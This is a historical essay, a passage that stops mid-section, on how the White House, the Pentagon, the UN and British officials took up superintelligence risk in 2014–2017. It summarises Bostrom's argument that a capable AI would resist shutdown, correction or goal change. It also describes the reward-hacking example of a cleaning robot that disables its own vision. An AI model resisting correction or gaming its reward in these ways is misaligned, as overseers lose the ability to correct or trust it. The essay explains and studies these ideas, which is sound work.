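# How governments and intelligence agencies first considered superintelligence risk, 2014–2017

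## What was the worry, and why did it reach governments around 2015?

Superintelligence risk is the possibility that people will build machines far more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and suffer extinction or another permanent disaster as a result. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about self-improving machines in 1965, but for the next half century the subject interested mainly philosophers, novelists and a few computer scientists. Between 2014 and 2017 it reached the White House, the Pentagon, the American intelligence agencies and several parliaments.

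Narrow AI performs particular tasks, such as recognising images or playing the board game Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. White House officials called it "General AI" in a definition that Robotics Law Journal (2016) reprinted. Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Every AI system in use in 2015 was narrow, and the dispute was about machines that nobody had built.

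### Bostrom's argument

The most detailed case for worry at the time was *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The book's argument has three main steps.

The first is that a machine could come to exceed human ability, perhaps quickly. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, lists the advantages Bostrom saw in digital minds: their owners can copy them, edit them, and add memory and processing power with ease. Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as a ratio:

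rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human engineers. Past what Bostrom called the crossover point, most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, progress slows. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate transition likely enough to take seriously, though he did not rule out a slow one. He argued that a single project might get so far ahead of its rivals that it could impose its goals on the world.

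Critics attacked this step more than the others, and Brundage reports three objections. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun all the others. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology (her stand-in for effort) reliably speeds it up, which casts doubt on the top half of the ratio. Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading figures in machine learning, suspected that AI research might run into exponentially growing complexity, which means the bottom half could rise steeply. None of them claimed to have settled the matter, and Brundage thought it could not be settled without a better account of what intelligence is.

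The second step is that a very capable machine need not have goals that people would approve of. Bostrom had already argued for this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have great skill of this kind and use it to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, not a forecast, and it leaves room for designers to give a machine good goals. But Bostrom thought simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

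The third step explains why mistaken goals would be hard to correct. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. These aims include acquiring resources, staying in operation and keeping the same goal, since an agent that is switched off or given a new goal will stop working towards the original one. None of this requires the machine to fear death or be hostile to people. Bostrom allowed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it in a bargain. Together with the first two steps, the thesis implies that a capable agent with the wrong goal would have reason to resist attempts to correct it.

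In Bostrom's best-known illustration, designers tell a factory system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the argument in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) and explained that the machine pursues the exact goal its designers gave it, which was a bad one. A common misreading is that the machine misunderstands what its designers wanted.

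GiveWell's staff found the danger plausible and worth preparing for, but called the argument highly speculative and gave reasons to doubt it. The argument assumes a system with a very wide range of action, but a narrower one that only read scientific papers and proposed experiments might change the world first. It also assumes an agent that chooses actions by scoring their consequences, but useful tools that don't work this way might arrive earlier. A system with a flawed goal might tamper with its own score and stop there. And the jump from below human level to above it could take a long time, as it did in chess, where programs needed decades to go from the level of a strong tournament player to beating everyone.

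### Why the question became public

The book came out while AI research was making real progress. In 2012 a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable connections that learns from examples, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers soon made similar gains in speech recognition and translation, and large companies began hiring AI researchers and buying their startups. In January 2014 Google acquired DeepMind, a London company whose founders openly aimed to build general intelligence. These events didn't show that AGI was near, but they made it harder to dismiss AI as a field that never delivered.

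Famous people then spoke publicly about the risk. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter on 2 August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that remark and a less quoted one, in effect addressed to governments, that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". Musk had also invested in the AI company Vicarious, and described his stake as a way to keep an eye on developments.

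The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in December. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he predicted that a machine able to match people would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He was responding to a question about an upgrade to the software he used to communicate. In the same article, Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, was less pessimistic. He expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" but admitted that nobody could know what would happen after that.

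Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers, publicized the worry but added no arguments to those Bostrom had already made at greater length.

### The open letter of January 2015

People inside the field acted next. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with existential risks, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. About 70 researchers attended and the organisers invited no reporters, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute released an open letter on 11 January, according to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists among the early signatories all three founders of DeepMind, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. More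 than 8,000 people eventually signed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was short and mild. Its signatories praised the potential benefits of AI, mentioned "potential pitfalls" without describing them, and recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. The nearest they came to a warning was the line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear. The signatories did not ask for a pause in research or for any action by governments.

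The detail was in an attached research agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published in a later version, also titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They began with near-term matters: jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy. They then divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification: proving that a system has the formal properties its designers specified.
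- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that, under orders to clean up as much dirt as possible, keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control: keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

Russell and colleagues only then turned to machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They adopted much of Bostrom's reasoning, including the point that a system pursuing a task would have reason to avoid being shut down or repurposed, and they called for work on "corrigible" systems, which lack that tendency. They argued that the problem was worth spending money on even if AGI was not likely, just as a modest chance of fire justifies home insurance, and that few researchers would confidently call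 the chance of success in AI negligible. They also quoted an earlier panel of the main American AI society, whose members were generally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion" (rapid, sustained self-improvement) but still wanted more research into it.

Many people who read about the letter in the news would have come away with a different impression of it. The BBC headlined its report *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the signatories had asked for more research, and ended it with Hawking's remarks from December. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), from the news agency AFP, was more balanced. It listed loss of control as one concern among several, alongside indiscriminate weapons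 and liability for driverless cars.

Some of the people involved were annoyed. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and a job for "a few people". Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, went further in an essay later that month, writing that a machine takeover was a science-fiction trope and would probably never happen (Littman, 2015). On 15 January, however, Musk pledged $10 million for the institute to distribute as research grants, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The Popular Science writer, who had accused other journalists of lying about the letter, then added a note conceding that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

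So the signatures are weak evidence of what AI researchers believed about existential risk. A person could sign because of Bostrom's argument, because of self-driving cars, or because more research on reliability is hard to oppose. Bengio signed although he doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen at all. GiveWell's staff could not tell how many signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control specifically. But the letter did show that many respected researchers would sign an agenda that included the subject, which made it easier for an official to raise the question without embarrassment.

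A second public event came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search exhaustively, and many experts had expected human champions to keep winning for about another decade. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games and partly by playing against itself. It was still narrow AI and could only play Go. Its victory was a reason to trust experts less when they said that a given advance was many years off, though it was not evidence about whether a machine's goals would match ours.

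### The bodies that took it up, and what the Pentagon wanted

In the United States, a few official and advisory bodies considered the question. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The NSTC issued the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. JASON, an independent group of scientists administered in this period by the non-profit MITRE Corporation, advises the government. Its report on AI for the Defense Department appeared in January 2017. The Defense Science Board (DSB) is a federal committee that independently advises the Secretary of Defense. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds outside research for the intelligence agencies.

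When the Pentagon came to the subject, its leaders were already developing the Third Offset Strategy, an attempt begun in 2014 to regain a military advantage over Russia and China through technology. The name refers to two earlier efforts, which The Washington Times (2015) summarised in a report on a speech by Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. The United States first relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger ground forces, then turned to precision-guided conventional weapons in the 1970s. By 2015 Work no longer thought the lead gained from precision-guided weapons was safe.

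Work's answer was AI and autonomy. In defence usage, autonomy means a system's ability to choose among courses of action within bounds that people set. It does not imply that the system has goals of its own. His premise was that advances in both would bring "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming", as he put it in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016). Brookings lists his five areas of focus: learning machines, human-machine collaboration, aids for individual soldiers such as exoskeletons, joint operations by crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and better autonomous weapons. He said the most important first step was to put AI and autonomy into the military's networks. According to NDU Press (2016), one of the two studies behind this thinking was the DSB's 2015 summer study on autonomy.

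The Pentagon therefore wanted more AI soon, in machines that commanders could rely on in combat. This gave it a practical interest in part of the open letter's agenda, because an army that uses learning systems needs to keep control of them and needs verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need). The Pentagon had much less reason to ask about machines that exceed human ability in every field, which no programme in the strategy was meant to produce.

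Work addressed the popular fear of AI at an Air Force conference in 2016. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that the Pentagon was not trying to build "Skynet", the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films, and that it aimed to strengthen human control of forces rather than replace it. His assurance was about the Pentagon's intentions, but Bostrom had argued that machines could be dangerous even if their makers meant no harm.

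## Who put the question before officials, and how?

The argument reached officials mostly through a small group of people, several of them at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Two of his colleagues wrote a chapter about it for the British government in 2014. Bostrom himself spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, and Musk says he raised the subject with President Obama. The British chapter and the UN webcast are public, but some of the better-known stories of contact with officials depend on one person's memory, or on a report that appeared nine years later.

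### A chapter for the British government, 2014

The UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser devoted the 2014 annual report to innovation and risk, and published a volume of evidence by outside experts alongside it. In the volume's tenth chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Future of Humanity Institute researchers Beckstead and Ord (2014) argued that policymakers should take account of threats to human survival even when the probability is low.

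They started by comparing natural dangers with man-made ones. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in each century, the probability of our having lasted this long would be

(1 − 1/500)^2,000 ≈ 0.018

or less than 2%. The true risk per century is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500. *Homo erectus* survived for about 1.8 million years, and the same reasoning gives a limit of roughly 1 in 5,000. (Beckstead and Ord put this second survival probability under 2% as well. It is closer to 2.7%, which hardly affects the argument.) Nobody can offer the same reassurance about dangers that people create. Nuclear weapons were less than 70 years old in 2014, and President Kennedy had put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at somewhere between one in three and even.

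On AI, Beckstead and Ord relied on what researchers in the field believed. In 2012 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Only 29 replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that the effect on humanity would be good or extremely good, and an 8% chance that it would be an existential catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord told readers not to take these numbers at face value, because experts in building AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting its effects on society, earlier predictions about AI had a mixed record, and most of the people surveyed had not answered.

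Beckstead and Ord contrasted the survey with the views of a sceptical panel of the main American AI society, which met in 2009. The panel, which Russell and colleagues later quoted, also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Beckstead and Ord objected that the panel had not explained its doubts and had included nobody who was worried. They concluded that nobody could rule out a real danger, since experts disagreed. They wanted the government to investigate further and to add long-term AI risk to its horizon scanning, the official practice of looking for distant threats and opportunities.

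This case includes almost none of Bostrom's reasons for expecting trouble. A civil servant who read the chapter would have learned that some specialists feared a catastrophe, but not why a machine with a badly chosen goal might resist correction. Beckstead and Ord were more specific about why governments would tend to neglect the problem. Every country benefits when the risk of extinction falls, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Regulators and industry would bear the costs of regulation, while the benefits would be spread thinly, largely among people not yet born. And governments usually learn by trial and error, which doesn't work if the first error is fatal.

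The volume carries a notice that its contents "do not represent policy of any government or organisation." Its publication shows that the subject had reached one office of the British government before the open letter of January 2015, but is not evidence that a minister read the chapter or agreed with it.

### The United Nations, October 2015

The best-documented briefing took place at UN headquarters in New York on 7 October 2015, as a side event to the General Assembly. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), the hosts were Georgia's mission to the UN and UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice. The event's title covered both national action plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers and "the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence". Georgia had been the first country to adopt a CBRN plan with UNICRI's support and was encouraging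 others to do the same. The hosts counted 130 participants from more than 65 countries.

UNICRI's staff wrote about AI mainly as something that terrorists might misuse, for example by using autonomous vehicles to deliver chemical or nuclear materials to a target. The staff did not name the speakers on AI or mention superintelligence.

The speakers were Bostrom and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who represented the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *AI safety at the United Nations* that the organisers had invited them to speak about how to avoid AI risk. In the fullest published account, by Gizmodo Australia, Bostrom told the delegates that there were plausible scenarios in which superintelligent systems become very powerful, and that nobody yet knew how to control them. He said that the solutions that "immediately spring to people's minds"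 fail on closer examination, and that people would need working controls before they built such a system. He asked for a new research field on the problem, staffed by leading mathematicians and computer scientists, and for a commitment that long-range AI projects should serve the common good of humanity.

The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) also reports that Bostrom called human activity a far bigger threat over the next century than natural disasters. Beckstead and Ord had made the same comparison a year earlier. Tegmark's talk is less well reported, although the recording shows that he spoke before Bostrom, for about twenty minutes.

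The meeting took place on 7 October, according to both UNICRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Gizmodo Australia wrongly dates it to 14 October, but the Oxford Martin School described it as "last week" on the 12th. Tegmark posted his link to the video on the 14th, which may explain the mistake.

A later UNICRI (2016) slide presentation about its planned Centre on AI and Robotics names both men and confirms that they spoke. The slides also list a December 2015 statement on making governments more aware of what AI could do. It was given by Georgia's ambassador, Kaha Imnadze, who chaired a group of countries concerned with CBRN risks. A second discussion took place at the General Assembly in October 2016, with a speaker from the technology company 1QBit. So the 2015 event had some institutional follow-up, although the stated aim was awareness of AI and robotics in general rather than research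 on control.

The 130 people in the audience had come to a meeting about chemical, biological and nuclear planning, so their attendance is weak evidence of interest in superintelligence. Tegmark began almost two hours into the recording, and some of them may have left by then. A side event also cannot adopt a resolution or commit a government to anything.

### Musk, Obama and the governors

Musk's best-known contact with an official is a private conversation with Obama. In a Twitter post that Fortune (2023) quotes, Musk wrote that he met Obama one-on-one only once while Obama was president, and used the meeting "to encourage AI regulation" rather than to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Fortune adds that the two had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, but does not establish that this was the meeting Musk meant.

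Musk was recalling events from about eight years earlier, and he had an interest in appearing to have warned the world early. He was also reportedly planning his own AI company when he gave this account. But his story fits his public statements in October 2014, when he favoured some regulatory oversight of AI. Obama partly confirmed it in an October 2016 interview with the magazine Wired, saying that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" about the superintelligent machine. The passage appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the control problem.

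Obama's remark makes it very likely that he had heard of Musk's concern about superintelligence by then. It does not confirm that the two discussed it alone or that Musk asked for regulation, and it does not show when any such conversation took place.

Musk may have said similar things to Pentagon leaders, but neither side seems to have publicly described such a conversation.

Musk's warning to the state governors is far easier to verify, because he gave it on stage. The National Governors Association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting* (2017) records that he joined Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, for the closing session in Providence, Rhode Island. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reported the same day, 15 July, that Musk called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and wanted the government to step in quickly. He told the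 governors that he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it. He was asking the audience to trust his access, since they could not inspect the systems themselves. He spoke after the White House and JASON had published their reports, so his warning cannot have influenced either.

### Written submissions to the White House, 2016

In 2016 the Office of Science and Technology Policy invited the public to comment on AI, and more than 120 people and organisations responded. These submissions are better evidence than recollections of private talks because their exact wording survives. MIRI's post quotes from those that dealt with safety or long-term outcomes.

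Bostrom replied for the Future of Humanity Institute and kept to four research topics that he called "shovel ready". The first was how to keep a learning system behaving as intended when people can rarely check its work. The second, which the institute had already worked on with DeepMind, was how to remove any incentive for a system to resist interruption. This turned part of his argument about instrumental goals into an engineering project. The third was systems that achieve their stated objective in destructive ways, and the fourth was how a machine could infer what people want when they are not perfectly rational.

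Andrew Critch of MIRI was more worried about how machine-learning researchers work. He wrote that they often build something and see what happens, because this is faster than predicting the result. He thought this was a bad way to approach the final development of a superintelligent machine, and recommended the practice of computer-security specialists, who try to break into their own systems to find weaknesses.

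Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and called for long-term work on its ethics.

Other respondents told the White House to worry less. Stephen Smith, writing for the main American AI society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom presented it. He still wanted public money for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, because automated systems can act faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" had no place in serious policy discussion. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce said fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient, though Bostrom's argument does not rely on that idea.

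MIRI selected the passages, so they don't show what share of the respondents were worried. They do show that in 2016 officials had written responses both raising and rejecting the concern, and that a leading professional society was among those who doubted Bostrom's case.

### Bostrom's consulting work

Some accounts of Bostrom's influence mention work for the Central Intelligence Agency. The evidence is a single sentence in his speaker biography for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, which says he had worked briefly as an expert consultant for the European Commission and for the CIA in Washington. The biography is undated but was written before *Superintelligence* came out, and it doesn't give the date or subject of the work. It also describes him as an expert on human enhancement and nanotechnology as well as AI, so the CIA could have consulted him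 about any of these, or about something else.

The policy advice section of Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* includes the US State Department's Global Futures Forum, the US President's Council on Bioethics, the UK Government Office for Science, a special adviser to the prime minister at 10 Downing Street, and the prime minister's office in Singapore. It does not name the CIA, though the list ends with "among others". The entries have no dates or subjects, and the one for the Council on Bioethics suggests that not all of the work concerned AI.

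Aeon reported in an earlier profile of Bostrom that he had given a keynote talk on extinction risks at a conference hosted by the State Department. American diplomats had therefore probably heard him on the subject before his book appeared, though it is unclear whether he said much about machines.

### Altman's letters and his alleged claim about China

Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a startup investment firm, before he became head of OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public through their lawsuit, Musk v. Altman, and Tech Emails lists it among the exhibits. Altman was suggesting a private project that would hold its technology for the world through some kind of non-profit, whereas the original Manhattan Project was a government programme to build the atomic bomb. He thought that people almost certainly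 could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first.

The email is strong evidence of what Altman told Musk in 2015, but he did not address it to any official or ask for government money in it. By the end of that year, he and Musk had helped found OpenAI as a private non-profit.

Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, summarised a report alleging that Altman told US officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and used this claim to argue for government funding of OpenAI. According to the summary, the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official called the story a "sales pitch".

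This is a second-hand account of private conversations from nine years earlier, and it should be treated as an allegation unless meeting notes or an on-the-record first-hand account support it. The agencies' failure to find a Chinese project does not prove that none existed, or that Altman knew his claim was false. If the story is accurate, Altman's message also differed from Bostrom's. Bostrom wanted research on control to come before a superintelligent machine, whereas a warning that China is ahead gives officials a reason to build one sooner.

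### Secret briefings and the limits of the record

Intelligence agencies and defence departments hold many of their discussions in secret. A classified briefing on AI in 2015 might have left no public trace, and the attendees might still be unable to talk about it. The documented contacts are therefore a minimum, and some officials may have heard a great deal more about superintelligence.

The surviving evidence is also lopsided. Bostrom's institute, MIRI and Musk wanted attention for the subject and had reason to publicise their access to governments, whereas an analyst who wrote an internal memo dismissing the idea would have had none. Historians who count only public contacts will probably overstate the role of those who sought publicity.

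The question also reached government without campaigners asking for meetings. Stuart Russell briefed JASON for its study of AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, gave evidence to the British Parliament in 2016. Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, had worked at the institute himself, as MIRI noted in a newsletter that year. He needed no outside briefing to learn the argument, so a list of meetings would not show that he knew it.

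Despite these gaps, it is reasonable to say that by the end of 2016 Obama knew of the concern, delegates at a UN meeting had heard it from Bostrom, and the White House had it in writing. The CIA once hired Bostrom, but that does not show that it knew about superintelligence risk early. The intelligence agencies' internal papers are mostly closed, so the evidence does not show that they ignored the subject either.

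Even when a briefing is well documented, we know little about what the listeners took from it, because most accounts come from the speakers. UNICRI's report of the New York meeting is an exception. The hosts wrote it, and they described a danger from terrorists. Obama's remarks to Wired are another. He concluded that it would be prudent to look for benchmarks showing that general intelligence was on the way, and he expected his children's or grandchildren's generation to see it coming and work out what to do.

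## What did the White House conclude in 2016?

President Obama's advisers concluded that fears of superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) published this conclusion in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that followed a summer of workshops and public consultation. The council's members accepted that harmful superintelligence might one day be possible. But they thought General AI was decades away, and that in the meantime the government should do almost the same things whether or not it was worried about superintelligence.

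### Five workshops

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced its new work on AI on 3 May 2016. That month the NSTC set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the report. The subcommittee's chairs were Ed Felten, a deputy chief technology officer at the White House, and Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Defense Department, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The subcommittee's duties included watching for "important technology milestones" in AI. Defence and intelligence officials therefore belonged to the body that wrote the passage on superintelligence, though the membership list doesn't show whether any of them discussed it.

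OSTP co-hosted five public workshops, and more than 2,000 people attended in person:

| Date in 2016 | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects |

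Some sources count only four workshops. In a Carnegie Mellon University press release, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) called the Pittsburgh event the third of four, and MIRI also counted four. They probably left out the Palo Alto event, which was part of a larger summit on entrepreneurship.

The early workshops were mostly about near-term problems. In Seattle, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that there was ample time to deal with AGI later and that people should work on jobs and privacy now. When an audience member questioned him, he added that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it grew more complex. In *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) wrote that Etzioni's opening set the tone for the day.

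Conn did not object to this emphasis, and argued in the article that it made sense to solve small failures in current systems early because they could become severe in more capable ones. For example, the designers of a project to improve traffic lights had at first forgotten about pedestrians. Anyone who writes down a goal for a machine can make the same mistake, and it matters more when the machine has more power. The institute behind the 2015 open letter was therefore defending near-term work as preparation for AGI four months before the White House did.

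### The workshop on safety and control

The Pittsburgh workshop came closest to the subject of superintelligence. Its organiser, William Scherlis of Carnegie Mellon, said that AI was still at a formative stage, so engineers could build safety and control into their methods from the start. Spice gave the example of a car that needs to get a person's attention to hand over control while driving through roadworks on a rainy night. A harder problem was keeping a system safe when it goes on learning, and so changing its behaviour, after people start using it.

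Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists two days of talks, including the public workshop with OSTP on 28 June. The workshop had 17 invited experts, among them Jason Matheny of IARPA, John Launchbury of DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and Andy Grotto of the National Security Council. Michael Littman, who had called a machine takeover a science-fiction trope, also spoke. None of the 17 came from an organisation devoted to long-term AI risk, although Matheny had once worked at Bostrom's institute.

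The speakers with closer ties to that debate appeared at a smaller technical session the day before. They included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had signed the open letter; and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google. Felten also spoke there, and the National Science and Technology Council later drew on the session for the report's chapter on safety.

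Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from June 2016 that several speakers mentioned. The NSTC quoted its five problems at length. All of them concern an imaginary cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, such as whether a stray phone is rubbish.
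- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean on a factory floor, and some of its habits are dangerous in an office.

Reward hacking and scalable oversight were also among the four research topics that Bostrom sent to OSTP that summer. But officials understood the problems differently from Bostrom. They thought the robot's intelligence was "deep but narrow", and that the general problem was how to give machines common sense. On that view, a smarter robot with a broader understanding of the world would be safer, whereas Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implied that better understanding would not guarantee better goals. The NSTC did not discuss another of his topics, the incentive a machine might have to resist interruption.

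The remedies in the safety chapter come from ordinary engineering. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued that developers should make a long list of possible bad outcomes and write specialised tests for each. These tests can work well for failures that somebody has thought of. Officials observed that engineering fields usually begin as a craft, pass through a commercial stage guided by rules of thumb, and mature once they have rigorous methods and a settled theory. They thought AI was still partly a craft. The report's nineteenth recommendation is that AI and safety professionals develop a mature field of AI safety engineering, as Stephen Smith had proposed for the main American AI society.

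In this chapter, officials wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot have justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. This is stricter than anything in the passage on General AI, but they did not make it a recommendation or suggest who would enforce it.

### What the public wrote

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for written comments of up to 2,000 words in June and closed the request on 22 July. The cover of OSTP's collected responses, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is dated 1 September, but Felten and Lyons (2016) announced their release on 6 September. The 161 responses came from slightly fewer people, since one man sent three and another sent the same text twice.

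The NSTC did not report how many respondents wrote about superintelligence. At least 14 of the 161 raised AGI, superintelligence or the danger of machines escaping human control, and a full count would probably be higher. Those respondents disagreed about what kind of problem this was.

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, reminded officials of an estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good had wanted a measure of what an "ultraintelligent" machine might be worth, and started from a claim that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the British economy. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much:

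£10^11 × 10^6 = £10^17

Good called this a "mega-Keynes". The number was partly a joke, but he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the effect could be enormous harm instead of benefit.

Sven Koenig, writing for a group of AI researchers in the Association for Computing Machinery, thought the public needed to hear less about superintelligence. He wrote that most experts agreed it was decades away and might never arrive, and he complained about the media's attention to celebrities who were not experts. He worried that exaggerating what AI can do could lead people to use it carelessly, and to turn against research when it disappointed them.

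Members of the public had other fears. Parham Sepehri warned of "super intelligence in hands of a few" and asked for laws to put AI in the public domain. Christopher Brouns asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, and imagined a machine that understands that people can turn it off and does not want them to. This resembles Bostrom's point about self-preservation, except that Brouns thought the danger would begin when machines became self-aware.

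Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in his own response that the concern was machines pursuing their programmed goals "all too well", not conscious machines rebelling. MIRI later published excerpts from the response.

Several respondents asked for public funding. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted early funding for systems that learn what their users value, so that the field would not have to react to serious problems after they occurred. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that companies and many academic groups would give safety research too little attention, and asked for more federal support.

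Few of the people most worried about superintelligence asked for new rules. Soares recommended against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI and because the technology could do much good in the near term. He suggested that policymakers instead encourage AI designers in different countries and companies to collaborate, which would make a race less likely. The National Science and Technology Council reported that commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable. Officials could therefore decline to regulate without rejecting MIRI's advice, although Musk had publicly favoured regulatory oversight.

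### The argument on General AI

The NSTC described the danger in about a hundred words. It began with the prediction of an intelligence explosion, also called the "singularity". In a "dystopian vision", humans lose control of their destiny "at best" and become extinct "at worst". The NSTC noted that the idea had long been a subject of science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It also described a "more positive view" held by many researchers, in which machines are helpers and teammates designed to be safe.

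This passage includes the self-improvement step of Bostrom's argument but leaves out his reasons for expecting a bad result, such as why a machine might have the wrong goals and why it would be hard to correct. The example of a robot that blinds itself to earn a reward would have helped, but it appears 25 pages later, in the chapter on safety, and the writers did not connect it with superintelligence.

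They did not rule out machines overtaking people, however. In a footnote, they doubted that explosive growth in intelligence was likely or even possible, and offered the alternative that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually "even after surpassing human intelligence".

Their reasoning about policy can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

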